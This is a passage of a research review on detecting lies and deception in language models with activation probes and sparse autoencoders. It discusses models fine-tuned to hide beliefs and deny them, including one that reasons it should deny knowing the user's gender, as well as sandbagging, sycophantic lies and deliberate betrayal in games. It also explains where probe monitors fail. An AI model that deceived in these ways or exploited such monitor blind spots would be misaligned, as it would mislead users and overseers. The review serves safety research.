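The probes raised alarms on less than 36% of responses when the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line, or spoke as an alien who had just arrived on Earth. A deceptive line alone was therefore not enough to trigger most alarms. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, the roleplay probe raised an alarm on 96% of responses and the other probe on 4%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to roleplay, false information or the subject of deception, and can't distinguish a lie from a harmless recital. They warn that the result may not apply to other probes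 or models.

The two studies label similar behaviour in opposite ways. Von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician who gives a false answer as lying, while Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant who does so as honest. A probe that detected every false statement would do very well in the first study and flag nearly every answer in a game of "Wrong Answers Only". The false alarms are therefore evidence against using these probes to detect deceptive intent, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wanted to do, but they don't show that a truth probe has failed. A developer has to decide whether to detect false statements or deceptive intent, and one direction may not work for both, as the next section discusses.

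### Is role-play lying?

One objection to the persona experiments is that an actor who plays a flat-earther isn't lying. He says something he believes is false, but without the intention to deceive that the traditional definition of lying requires. A model prompted to play the same role might, unlike the actor, sincerely adopt the false belief, as *Did you lie?* warns. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) uses a looser definition that doesn't require an intention to deceive, but a model still lies only if it outputs a false statement while demonstrably "knowing" the truth.

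In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) examined whether a model's beliefs change when it plays a role. They had models play historical figures, such as Darwin, and used truth probes to score claims that the figure would have believed but that are false today. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1. They compared prompting with several kinds of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

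Prompts changed what the models said but had little effect on how they represented the truth. Fine-tuning Llama on 300 in-character answers raised the claims' scores by only 0.05. A more intensive method, which also trained the model to describe itself as the character, raised them by 0.124. The largest increase, 0.28, came from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. That increase was measured on a different set of statements, which denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible for them.

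The models' behaviour gives partly independent evidence. The researchers made each model state a false claim, then asked whether it was sure, given that many experts disagreed. The model fine-tuned on 300 answers defended the claim 14.2% of the time, compared with 62.3% for the model given more intensive character training and 56% for the emergently misaligned model.

These results suggest that a one-line persona prompt, like those von Klinski and colleagues used, leaves most of the model's default beliefs in place. But the evidence is partly circular, because Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on the kind of true and false statements that produced misleading probes elsewhere. They also placed the claims in the user's messages, so the model was reading the claims rather than asserting them. However, moving the claims to the model's own messages made no significant difference.

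The objection is therefore partly right about the word "lie". "Falsehood detector" would be a more accurate name for the new probe, because the persona test doesn't test for an intention to deceive. But the objection doesn't affect the conclusion that the earlier probes misread the model, which requires only that the activations distinguish what the assistant would call true from what it would call false. The false answers can also still do harm. A user who asks a chatbot to play an astrologer knows what to expect, but if a developer has set the persona without the user's knowledge, the user may take its advice seriously.

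A clearer test of lying needs a model that demonstrably believes one thing and says another without playing a role. *Did you lie?* trains 13 such models. One writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny this, then denies it in its reply. The paper also checks that the belief affects other tasks, such as choosing feminine forms when translating into French.

Even new probes trained for each of these models did much worse than probes had done on prompted lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so chance is 0.5. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for a probe based on the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "Did you lie?" probe. The first probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, so it ranked many lies above honest answers, but its threshold was in the wrong place.

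When an ordinary model was given the same secret about the user's gender in a prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85. The probe's later failure therefore seems to come from the fine-tuning, not the kind of lie. Fine-tuning might have weakened the distinction between honest and dishonest answers, or moved it somewhere the probe no longer found it.

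## Is there one representation of honesty or several?

False statements, lies and attempts to mislead usually occur together, but not always. Mary, for example, misled John with a true statement about Valentino's illness. If a model has separate signals for truth, honesty and intent, a detector based on one of them will miss cases that only another would reveal. Researchers disagree about whether even truth has a single signal.

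### One direction, many, or a range

Marks and Tegmark found evidence for a general truth direction, as did Bürger and colleagues. Their probes worked on topics absent from the training data, and adding negated statements to that data fixed a major failure.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue for many directions in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained linear probes to predict whether a language model's answers were correct, using seven sets of questions that included trivia, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred between the trivia sets but mostly not between other pairs of sets. A probe trained on six sets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted sum of six probes, each trained on one of the six sets, also did much worse.

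However, the wrong answers in this study were mistakes, not lies. A model may have separate signals for failing to recall a fact and for making an arithmetic error, and still have a single signal for saying what it doesn't believe. "Orthogonal" is also too strong. Azizian and colleagues call directions near-orthogonal when their cosine is below 0.5, but two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

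Whether a researcher finds one truth direction or two in a model can also depend on which layer they probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on similar statements but ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same data worked on both. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the general truth direction and the one that depends on negation were about equally strong. In later layers, the general direction dominated.

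*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that do so in a few related domains, and some that do so in only one. A probe trained on a single domain picks up a mixture of these directions, so it can fail in other domains even if the model has a direction that works in all of them.

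### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

To test this, Ying and colleagues collected true and false statements of five types:

- **Definitional:** a triangle has three sides.
- **Empirical:** water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- **Logical:** if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- **Fictional:** Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- **Ethical:** judgements about whether an action, such as giving a jury correct information, is wrong.

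They added two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, the new answer counted as a lie. In the matching honest example, the expert preferred the model's original answer. The model agreed with the expert in both cases, so a probe could not distinguish the lies from the honest answers by detecting agreement.

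The other dataset, called expectation-inverted, used the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." Following this prompt means making false statements, so the researchers labelled false statements as honest and true ones as lies.

In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of the five types of truth worked well on the others, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data scored about 0.28 on the five types, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones. However, a single linear probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best specialised probe.

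### What the all-domain probe may be reading

The labels explain part of this pattern. Suppose the model has one activation for truth and another for whether a statement is what the prompt asked for:

| Prompt | Statement | Activations | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me a fact | True | (1, 1) | Honest |
| Tell me a fact | False | (−1, −1) | Lie |
| Pretend to be dishonest | True | (1, −1) | Lie |
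| Pretend to be dishonest | False | (−1, 1) | Honest |

A probe trained on the first two rows learns the direction (1, 1). It scores the other two statements 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, close to the measured 0.55. A probe trained on all four rows learns (0, 1), which classifies every row correctly but gives no weight to truth.

The general direction that Ying and colleagues found may therefore be partly a direction for meeting expectations. Their labels also conflict with those of von Klinski and colleagues, who count a true answer as honest even if it breaks an instruction. A probe should fail the expectation-inverted test if it follows only truth, and the compliance test if it follows only expectations. Researchers need to agree on what honesty is in these cases before asking whether a model has one honesty direction.

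The result for sycophancy does not depend on this choice of labels. If a model marks sycophantic agreement only by registering that its answer is false, as the previous sections suggested it might, a good truth probe should catch sycophantic lies. These probes mostly didn't. But many of the questions were at university level, and Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes become less reliable when checking a statement takes several steps. The model may also have sincerely deferred to the expert. It gave in more often when it was less confident, and a person who changes their answer on a physicist's advice isn't lying. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only questions on which the model had been confident, and got similar results when they kept only questions it had first answered correctly.

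Another reason for caution about the all-domain probe is that its training data included every kind of lie in the test. Suppose ordinary lies change only the first of two activations, and sycophantic lies change only the second. A probe along (1, 1) would detect both, even though the model has no shared signal for them. The probe's success shows that one linear detector can cover all these datasets, but not that the model uses one concept for them or that the detector would catch a new kind of lie.

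### A measure that predicts transfer

The researchers also tested whether the angle between two probes predicts how well one will work on the other's data. The ordinary cosine gives every dimension equal importance. But the activations in this study varied mostly along fewer than 100 directions, in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Two probes may differ greatly in dimensions that hardly vary and still give almost the same scores. The researchers therefore used a version called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

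Cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. For example, two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. If the first activation has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the new measure is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) = 0.83, because the probes' weights differ only on the second activation, which hardly varies.

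This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC when probes moved from one dataset to another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Low ordinary cosines, like those Azizian and colleagues reported, are therefore weak evidence that a model represents truth separately in each domain. Their probes also failed on new tasks, and a better measure of angle would not change that result.

The 98% is less surprising given that the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of the probes was trained on the test domain and separates it almost perfectly, so any probe that agrees closely with it must also be accurate. The measure explains why a probe transferred or failed, but a developer can't use it to predict failure on an unknown kind of lie, because calculating it requires a probe trained on that kind.

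### Removing directions one at a time

Better evidence for a range of directions comes from removing them. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until they had five general directions at right angles to each other. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains. New probes could still separate true from false within a single domain, but they were near chance on the others.

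Some of these leftover directions may reflect how the researchers made the datasets. A language model wrote most of the statements. If its false statements about fiction had a characteristic wording, a probe could detect that wording and fail on every other domain, just as a probe that detected a truth signal specific to fiction would.

A steering experiment gives some evidence against that explanation. The researchers added the directions to Llama-3.1-8B's activations and measured the ratio of the probability it gave the correct answer to a factual question to the probability it gave an incorrect one. On average, the domain-specific directions multiplied this ratio by about 1.05, and the general direction multiplied it by about 0.93. Most of the specific directions had some influence on the model's answers, while the general direction slightly harmed them. Both effects are small, and the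 test covered only factual questions, which favours directions learned from factual statements. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination that is useful for monitoring but plays no part in producing the model's answers.

They also compared chat models with the base models they were trained from. Probes trained on four of the types of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for 70B and 0.59 for 8B. The probes were trained on the same statements in each case, so narrow training data alone can't explain the drop. Further training seems to have moved the models' representations of sycophantic lies away from those of other falsehoods. Two pairs of Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

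### Matching probes to kinds of deception

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors of intent. Like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the researchers trained probes on true facts that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive. They wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion, concealment and white lies. They trained a probe on each pair and tested the probes on ten datasets of responses by Gemma 2 9B.

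| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Generic honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 | – |
| One probe for all ten datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The researchers chose the single probe using examples kept out of the test. For the last row, they ran every probe on each test dataset and reported whichever did best. Picking the best probe this way requires the correct labels, which a developer monitoring new conversations does not have, so 0.108 is an upper limit found after the fact. Some of it may also be luck. If 16 probes all had a true AUROC of 0.70, and their measured scores had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest score would be about 0.75 on average.

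Luck doesn't explain the whole gain. The probe that ranked first on half of a dataset also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The researchers also generated test data for each type of deception. The matching probe beat the generic one for 12 of the 16 types, though it was among the top three for only eight. These tests favoured matching because the researchers had prompted the model to perform the same type of deception that the probe's instructions described, whereas real deceptions aren't labelled by type.

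The probes for the 16 types also fell into four groups, with probes in the same group giving similar scores, so the types don't correspond to 16 separate signals. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies agreed especially closely, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.97.

In a separate analysis, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token positions. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture intent rather than content.

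The figures don't fully support that conclusion. The share of variance depends on how widely the researchers varied each choice. They tried many instructions but only three layers in Gemma, and all the fact datasets contained short factual statements. Including real lies in the training examples might have made the choice of data account for much more of the variance. An instruction to deceive also changes the model's role and what would count as obeying, so a probe that depends on the instruction may be detecting either of these changes.

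One of their examples suggests that a deception probe may respond to whether the model obeys its instructions. The model, told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, admitted that Boeing had known about a software fault. The generic probe flagged this truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not. The researchers suggest that the generic probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

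### Do more complex probes or larger models help?

A more flexible probe might separate every kind of lie even if one straight line can't. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared several kinds of probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, training them on ordinary lies and testing them on four other kinds. The table gives AUROCs for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

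| Probe | Claiming to be human or an AI | Hiding the user's gender | Wrong answers on hazardous topics | Denying hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Two dimensions, truth and negation | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Linear plus products of activations | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Linear, trained on half of the test dataset | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

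The more complex probes helped in a few cases but had no consistent advantage. In the last row, a linear probe could separate most of the lies when it was trained on examples from the same dataset, although it also had the help of a follow-up question about deception. The main problem with the earlier probes was therefore mostly their direction rather than their simple form, so more flexible probes may be the wrong remedy.

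When the model falsely denied having hazardous knowledge, the probes ranked its lies as more honest than truthful answers. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to ordinary fabrications. But these denials also refuse harmful requests, as the model was trained to do, so a probe that had learned to recognise approved behaviour would make the same error. The score of 0.95 has a similar weakness, because a probe trained on these examples might detect denials in general. The inversion was much weaker in Gemma 2 27B, where the linear probe's AUROC was 0.35, so it isn't a fixed feature of this kind of lie.

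Mixing fabrications, omissions and exaggerations in the training data never gave the best result. But the researchers used only 1,000 examples from their collection of these lies, so the mixture contained few of each kind.

Lie detectors tend to be more accurate on more capable models. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving tested four detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They prompted the models to lie for a wide range of reasons and retrained the trainable detectors for each model. The rank correlation between a model's capability and a detector's accuracy was between 0.41 and 0.71. This could happen whether a model has one honesty signal or several, since either might become clearer in a more capable model.

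The improvement also applies only to prompted lies. On the 13 models trained to lie, the median balanced accuracy of a detector based on answers to unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance, and the two activation probes also did worse. A language model given the trained models' reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had trained these models on examples whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

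The detectors seem to have failed for different reasons. The probe based on the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues was also near chance when an ordinary model, without fine-tuning, was prompted to keep the user's gender secret. The "Did you lie?" probe had trouble with this kind of lie only after fine-tuning.

### Separate signals or narrow training data?

A probe may fail on a new kind of lie because the model represents that lie differently, or because the probe learned something peculiar to its training examples. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a clear case of the second problem. They trained a probe on deception in role-play, and its AUROC was 0.71 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.61 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance.

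They then broke the role-play activations into 100 principal components and limited the probe to between 8 and 15 of them on average. The AUROCs rose to about 0.93 and 0.83, close to those of probes trained on the new scenarios. Choosing the components required labelled examples from the new scenarios, so these figures are another ceiling. But the probe still learned all its weights from role-play, so the role-play data already contained a signal that worked elsewhere. The original probe had given too much weight to other features.

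More varied training data can have a similar effect. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 152,980 transcripts from 28 families of data, then tested them on seven of the models from *Did you lie?* and one of their own. The probes distinguished false denials of a hidden goal from true ones with AUROCs of at least 0.90 in five of the eight models. These probes were also more complex, so the varied data may not be the only cause. By contrast, the varied instruction pairs of Natarajan and colleagues did not help in *Did you lie?*, where median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Those pairs vary the instruction while the response stays a true fact, whereas the *Telling FIBS* dataset contains many kinds of falsehood.

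Representations of some kinds of deception overlap only partly, even when researchers have examples of both. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told because a scenario gave it a reason to. For invented facts, the directions for the two kinds of lie had a cosine of 0.52, compared with 0.01 by chance. Probes trained on spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.89 on spontaneous deception. The two kinds clearly share a signal in this model. The rest of each direction could reflect a separate signal or differences between the prompts.

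The case for separate signals is stronger in trials where a model was prompted to lie but failed to do so, which *Representations in Motion* (2026) examined. The activations in these trials resembled those of successful lies along the direction that separates honest answers from lies, but resembled neither true nor false statements along the direction that separates those two. A single honesty signal would not produce this pattern. However, the failed and successful lies had the same kind of prompt, so the honest–lie direction may represent the instruction to lie rather than an intention to lie.

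*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the wording of the prompt the same. Agents promised to cooperate in a game, and some deliberately broke their promises. Others chose to cooperate, but the game reversed their move. A classifier trained on activations at the moment of decision separated the deliberate betrayals from the accidental ones perfectly, while one that used the messages had an AUROC of only 0.65. However, there were only 25 accidental betrayals, and the two groups had also chosen different moves, so the classifier may have detected the chosen move instead of an intent to deceive. A better test would compare agents that choose the same move, where some planned it when they made the promise and others changed their minds afterwards.

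## How can one tell whether a distinction is lost, unused or misread?

When a probe fails on a new kind of lie, the model may not represent the distinction, or it may represent it in a way the probe missed. Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information the probe found. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by decoding the concept on data where it no longer correlates with other features, comparing the result with an untrained network, removing or swapping the concept to see whether the model's behaviour changes, and repeating the tests with a different method.

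### Decoding on decorrelated data

One way to decorrelate two properties is to cross them, as *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. Suppose in training, the instruction to pick up a cup always comes with a red tablecloth, and the instruction to open a drawer with a blue one. The test swaps the tablecloths. A robot that opens the drawer when told to pick up the cup is responding to the tablecloth instead of the instruction. The paper's "shortcut rate" is the percentage of test episodes in which the robot attempts the task that matches the visual cue instead of the instructed one.

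The shortcut rate shows which property controls the robot's behaviour, but not whether its network also represents the other property. To find out, a researcher can train a probe to read the instruction from the network's activations, using equal numbers of all four combinations of instruction and tablecloth. A probe that relied only on the tablecloth would then be right half the time, so a probe that scores much higher on new examples must be using something else.

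A probe can tolerate some correlation in its training data. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,459 sentences labelled for tense, voice, sentiment and subject area. They trained probes on two language models, using data in which pairs of concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, were increasingly correlated. The probes identified the concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse beyond that. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the correlation between honesty and obedience was 0.96, well above that level. If two concepts always occur together, no method can separate them without further assumptions, though in theory a couple of exceptions can be enough to tell them apart.

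Testing both concepts on the same examples also helps. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) warn in *ICON Decomposition* that methods that test one concept at a time flag concepts that are merely correlated with the outcome or with each other. Someone who probes only for honesty may get a high score and never learn that a probe for obedience gives the same answers.

### Comparing with an untrained network

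Even on decorrelated data, a probe's success may have little to do with the network's training, as with the agents that hid from a seeker. A network with random weights still passes on a scrambled version of its input. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) decoded one simple property from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

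If the probe does much better on the trained network than on the untrained one, training has created the distinction or made it easier to read. If it does worse, training has suppressed the distinction, as Hermann and Lampinen found for the less favoured of two redundant properties. Equal scores are harder to interpret. The information may be left over from the input, but the network may still use it. The network with the 98% score later learned to report that same property perfectly.

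A control task checks the probe instead of the network. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, researchers give each word a random label, so that "cat" might always be 1 and "run" always 0, and train a probe to predict the labels. A probe that predicts these random labels well must have memorised the words, so its high score on a real concept could also come from memorising.

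### Removing or swapping the concept

The simplest way to test whether a network uses a distinction is to change only the relevant concept in the input and check whether the output changes. If it does, the network must represent the difference somewhere, even if a probe failed to find it. If it doesn't, the network may have lost the distinction or may represent it without using it.

To test whether a model uses a distinction that a probe can read, researchers can delete the distinction from the activations. Elazar and colleagues (2021) used a linear probe to find the direction of a property, removed that direction and measured how the model's performance changed. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, report that in those experiments, how well a probe could read a property did not necessarily match how much the task depended on it. They also cite later work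 on when such a test is valid. The removal has to be complete, because a remaining trace could sustain the behaviour, and selective, because damage to other concepts could itself change the behaviour.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of information that is readable but has little effect. The paper looked for directions that relate a concept to the broader concept above it in a hierarchy. In four language models, these directions identified the relation with an accuracy of about 0.5 to 0.9. Most settings scored 0.35 to 0.7 on a separate measure of how far the directions controlled the model's word predictions, but Qwen3 14B often scored low despite reasonable accuracy. Qwen may hardly use the relation, or it may use a version that these directions don't capture.

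A swap is gentler than a deletion, because it replaces activations with ones that the same network produces for a similar input. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used swaps to trace visual cues through image classifiers. For each image, they made a copy without the cue, such as a bird without its usual background. They kept only the pairs in which removing the cue lowered the network's score for its original answer, so every cue they studied was in use. They then ran the original image through the network and, at one layer, replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy. Their measure of success is

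W = (score with the cue − score after the swap) / (score with the cue − score without the cue)

Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 8 with the cue and 5 without it. If a swap at an early layer lowers the score to 5.3, W is (8 − 5.3)/(8 − 5) = 0.9, so the swap has removed most of the cue's effect. If a swap at a late layer lowers the score only to 7.7, W is 0.1.

Wang and Lu found this kind of decline in several datasets and types of network. At first, the cue's influence spread beyond its original location, but a swap at that location still worked. In later layers, the swap stopped working. A researcher who tried only a late layer would conclude that the network ignored the cue, even though removing it from the image changed the score. The same could happen in a language model, where information also moves from word to word between layers. When a swap has no effect, the researcher should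 therefore repeat it at earlier layers and other positions.

The opposite mistake is to find a cue in a network and assume that the network relies on it. *Representation Is Not Reliance* (ICML 2026) tests this assumption in image classifiers. It identifies visual patterns that serve as shortcuts in a model trained on biased images, and finds that the same patterns are still separable in a model trained without the bias, which had no such shortcut to learn. Detecting a shortcut cue with a probe therefore does not prove that a model has learned to use the shortcut.

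The patterns also predicted the labels again when the biased distribution was restored, but this is less informative, because any cue that a network represents will predict the label in data where the two are correlated. The evidence that the network used the patterns comes from the paper's interventions, in which weakening the patterns changed how much the predictions relied on them. The choice of layer mattered here too, because the patterns were traceable through most of the network and became weaker only in the final stage, which pools spatial detail before classification.

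### Can the angle between two probes replace an intervention?

Interventions take work, so a measure that revealed use from the probes alone would be convenient. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, a student workshop paper, proposes the angle between a probe for the task and a probe for the shortcut:

CDRE = |cos(w_c, w_s)|

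Here w_c is the weight vector of the task probe and w_s is that of the shortcut probe. CDRE stands for correlation-dependent representational entanglement, and a higher value means w_c and w_s are more closely aligned.

Singh fine-tuned two language models with about 1 billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to classify sentences as positive or negative. Some of the training sentences had an added cue. With the capitalization cue, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lowercase. With the speaker cue, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:".

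Adding the capitalization cue to 99% of training sentences lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences from 93.2% to 49.0% for Llama and from 91.8% to 60.2% for Gemma. With the speaker cue, Gemma still reached 84.2%. Probes could read the speaker cue almost perfectly, so it was present in the activations, but its CDRE at the end of training was below 0.01 in both models, compared with 0.28 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma for capitalization. Singh concludes that a shortcut does harm when its direction aligns with the task direction, and that a shortcut can be decodable without doing harm.

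The speaker cue was harmful in some runs. In the same series of tests, Llama's accuracy was 30 percentage points lower without the prefix than with it. In later runs with more training data, the gap was 14 points.

Angles aside, the two cues also differ in whether they appeared in the test sentences. Those sentences had no speaker prefix, so a model that relied on the prefix would not be misled by it and could use the words instead. But ordinary text is mostly lowercase, which was the cue for "positive", so a model that followed capitalization would call nearly every test sentence positive and score about 50%, close to Llama's 49.0%.

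The models probably did use the speaker prefix. In the later runs, they classified 100% and 99.7% of prefixed sentences correctly, compared with 93.2% and 91.8% when trained without a cue. The prefix is therefore a poor example of a decodable but unused cue. A better test would put "Speaker 1:" before negative sentences and check whether the models changed their answers.

The angles are uncertain. Singh fitted the probes for these cues on sets of only 100 sentences. Each layer has more than 1,000 activations, so many directions can separate 100 examples perfectly, and the angle depends partly on which one the fitting procedure picks. The paper's text gives the speaker cue's CDRE as below 0.01, but its training graphs show values of about 0.08 to 0.15. These overlap with the values for a third cue, the number of words that two sentences share, which Singh treats as entangled. CDRE is also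 an ordinary cosine, and Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosines predict how probes behave much less well than cosines that account for the variance of the activations.

### A training penalty based on the angle

Singh also tried to prevent shortcut learning by adding a penalty to the training objective:

L = L_task + 0.1 × L_CDRE

L_task is the usual error on the task. L_CDRE is large when the last layer's projections onto the task and shortcut directions are correlated. After the first 50 training steps, the method refits the two probes every 10 steps on a balanced set of examples, so the developer has to know the shortcut in advance and label it. The table shows accuracy on test data where the cue is absent or uninformative, after training with the cue at 99%.

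| Cue | Model | Ordinary training | With the penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | +10.0 |
| Capitalization | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | +10.0 |
| Shared words | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | +10.0 |
| Shared words | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | +10.0 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | −0.2 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | −0.2 |

Singh takes the pattern as support for the measure, since the penalty helped only where the angle indicated entanglement. But all four gains are exactly 10.0 points, across two models and two unrelated tasks, and both losses are exactly 0.2. Even if the true average gain were the same in all four cases, gains that varied independently between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points would agree to a tenth of a point only about four times in a million. Singh does not comment on the coincidence. The penalty results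 also come from a single random seed. Singh repeated the other experiments with three more seeds, but the graphs of those runs are labelled "illustrative". Until someone reproduces the gains, they are weak evidence that the penalty works or that the angle indicates use.

### Repeating the test with another instrument

A negative result may come from the measurement method, so the last test is to change that method. The lie detectors in the earlier section improved greatly, with no change to the model, when researchers read a different token and added decorrelated examples. Researchers can also use a nonlinear probe, try another layer, or retrain the last layer, which both tests for the distinction and changes the model.

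A second method is a useful check on the first only if it doesn't share the same fault. Sparse autoencoders are an obvious choice for checking probes because, unlike probes, they don't require the researcher to name a concept and label examples of it, but correlated concepts can make their results misleading too.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It turns each list of activations into a longer list of numbers, called latents, of which only a few are active at a time, and then reconstructs the original activations from them:

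a = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations, a is the list of latents and x′ is the reconstruction. W_enc and W_dec are weights, and b_enc and b_dec are biases. Each latent has its own direction in W_dec. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, usually with a penalty or limit on the number of active latents. Researchers hope each latent will then represent one concept, such as "Canada" or "French poetry".

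### How one latent comes to mix two concepts

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that this hope fails when an autoencoder has fewer latents than there are concepts and the concepts are correlated. The simplest case in the paper has two concepts and one latent. The concepts' directions are at right angles, so the activations keep them perfectly distinct.

For example, suppose the concepts are agreement, at (1, 0), and sycophancy, at (0, 1), and sycophancy occurs only with agreement. Agreement occurs alone in 30% of inputs, both occur in 10%, and neither occurs in the other 60%. If the latent's direction is the unit vector l, the best reconstruction of x is (l · x)l and the squared error is |x|² − (l · x)².

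A latent that points exactly along agreement reconstructs agreement perfectly but misses sycophancy entirely. Tilting it about 17° towards sycophancy adds a small error on the common inputs but greatly reduces the error on the rare ones.

| Input | Share of inputs | Error of a pure agreement latent | Error of a latent tilted by 17° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement only, (1, 0) | 30% | 0 | 0.08 |
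| Agreement and sycophancy, (1, 1) | 10% | 1 | 0.45 |
| Average | | 0.100 | 0.070 |

The tilted latent has the lower average error, so training tends to produce it. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. Minimizing squared error also made the linear autoencoder in the earlier section merge honesty and instruction-following, but here the instrument merges the concepts, while the model under study keeps them separate. A researcher who found one latent for agreement in general and none for sycophancy might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't distinguish them.

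A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here because sycophancy never occurs without agreement, so tilting the latent doesn't make it active more often. When two concepts were only loosely correlated and each could occur alone, a strong enough penalty prevented hedging. When the concepts tended to exclude each other, the latent took on a negative component of the other concept, and a stronger penalty didn't help either. When the concepts were independent, the latent represented only its own concept.

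With two latents, the autoencoder recovered both of the loosely correlated concepts. But extra latents cause another problem, absorption, when one concept is a special case of another. A latent for American cities may stay inactive for New York and Detroit because more specific latents represent them instead. Widening the autoencoder makes absorption worse but reduces hedging.

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continued training. If an old latent had been hedging, it should lose the part of its direction that a new latent now covers. The old latents shifted towards or away from the new directions more than chance would predict. The effect shrank sharply as the autoencoders got wider, but it was still present at 65,536 latents, the widest they tested. In one case, a new latent came to respond to style sheet links in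 web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets and other files.

### Better reconstruction, worse concepts

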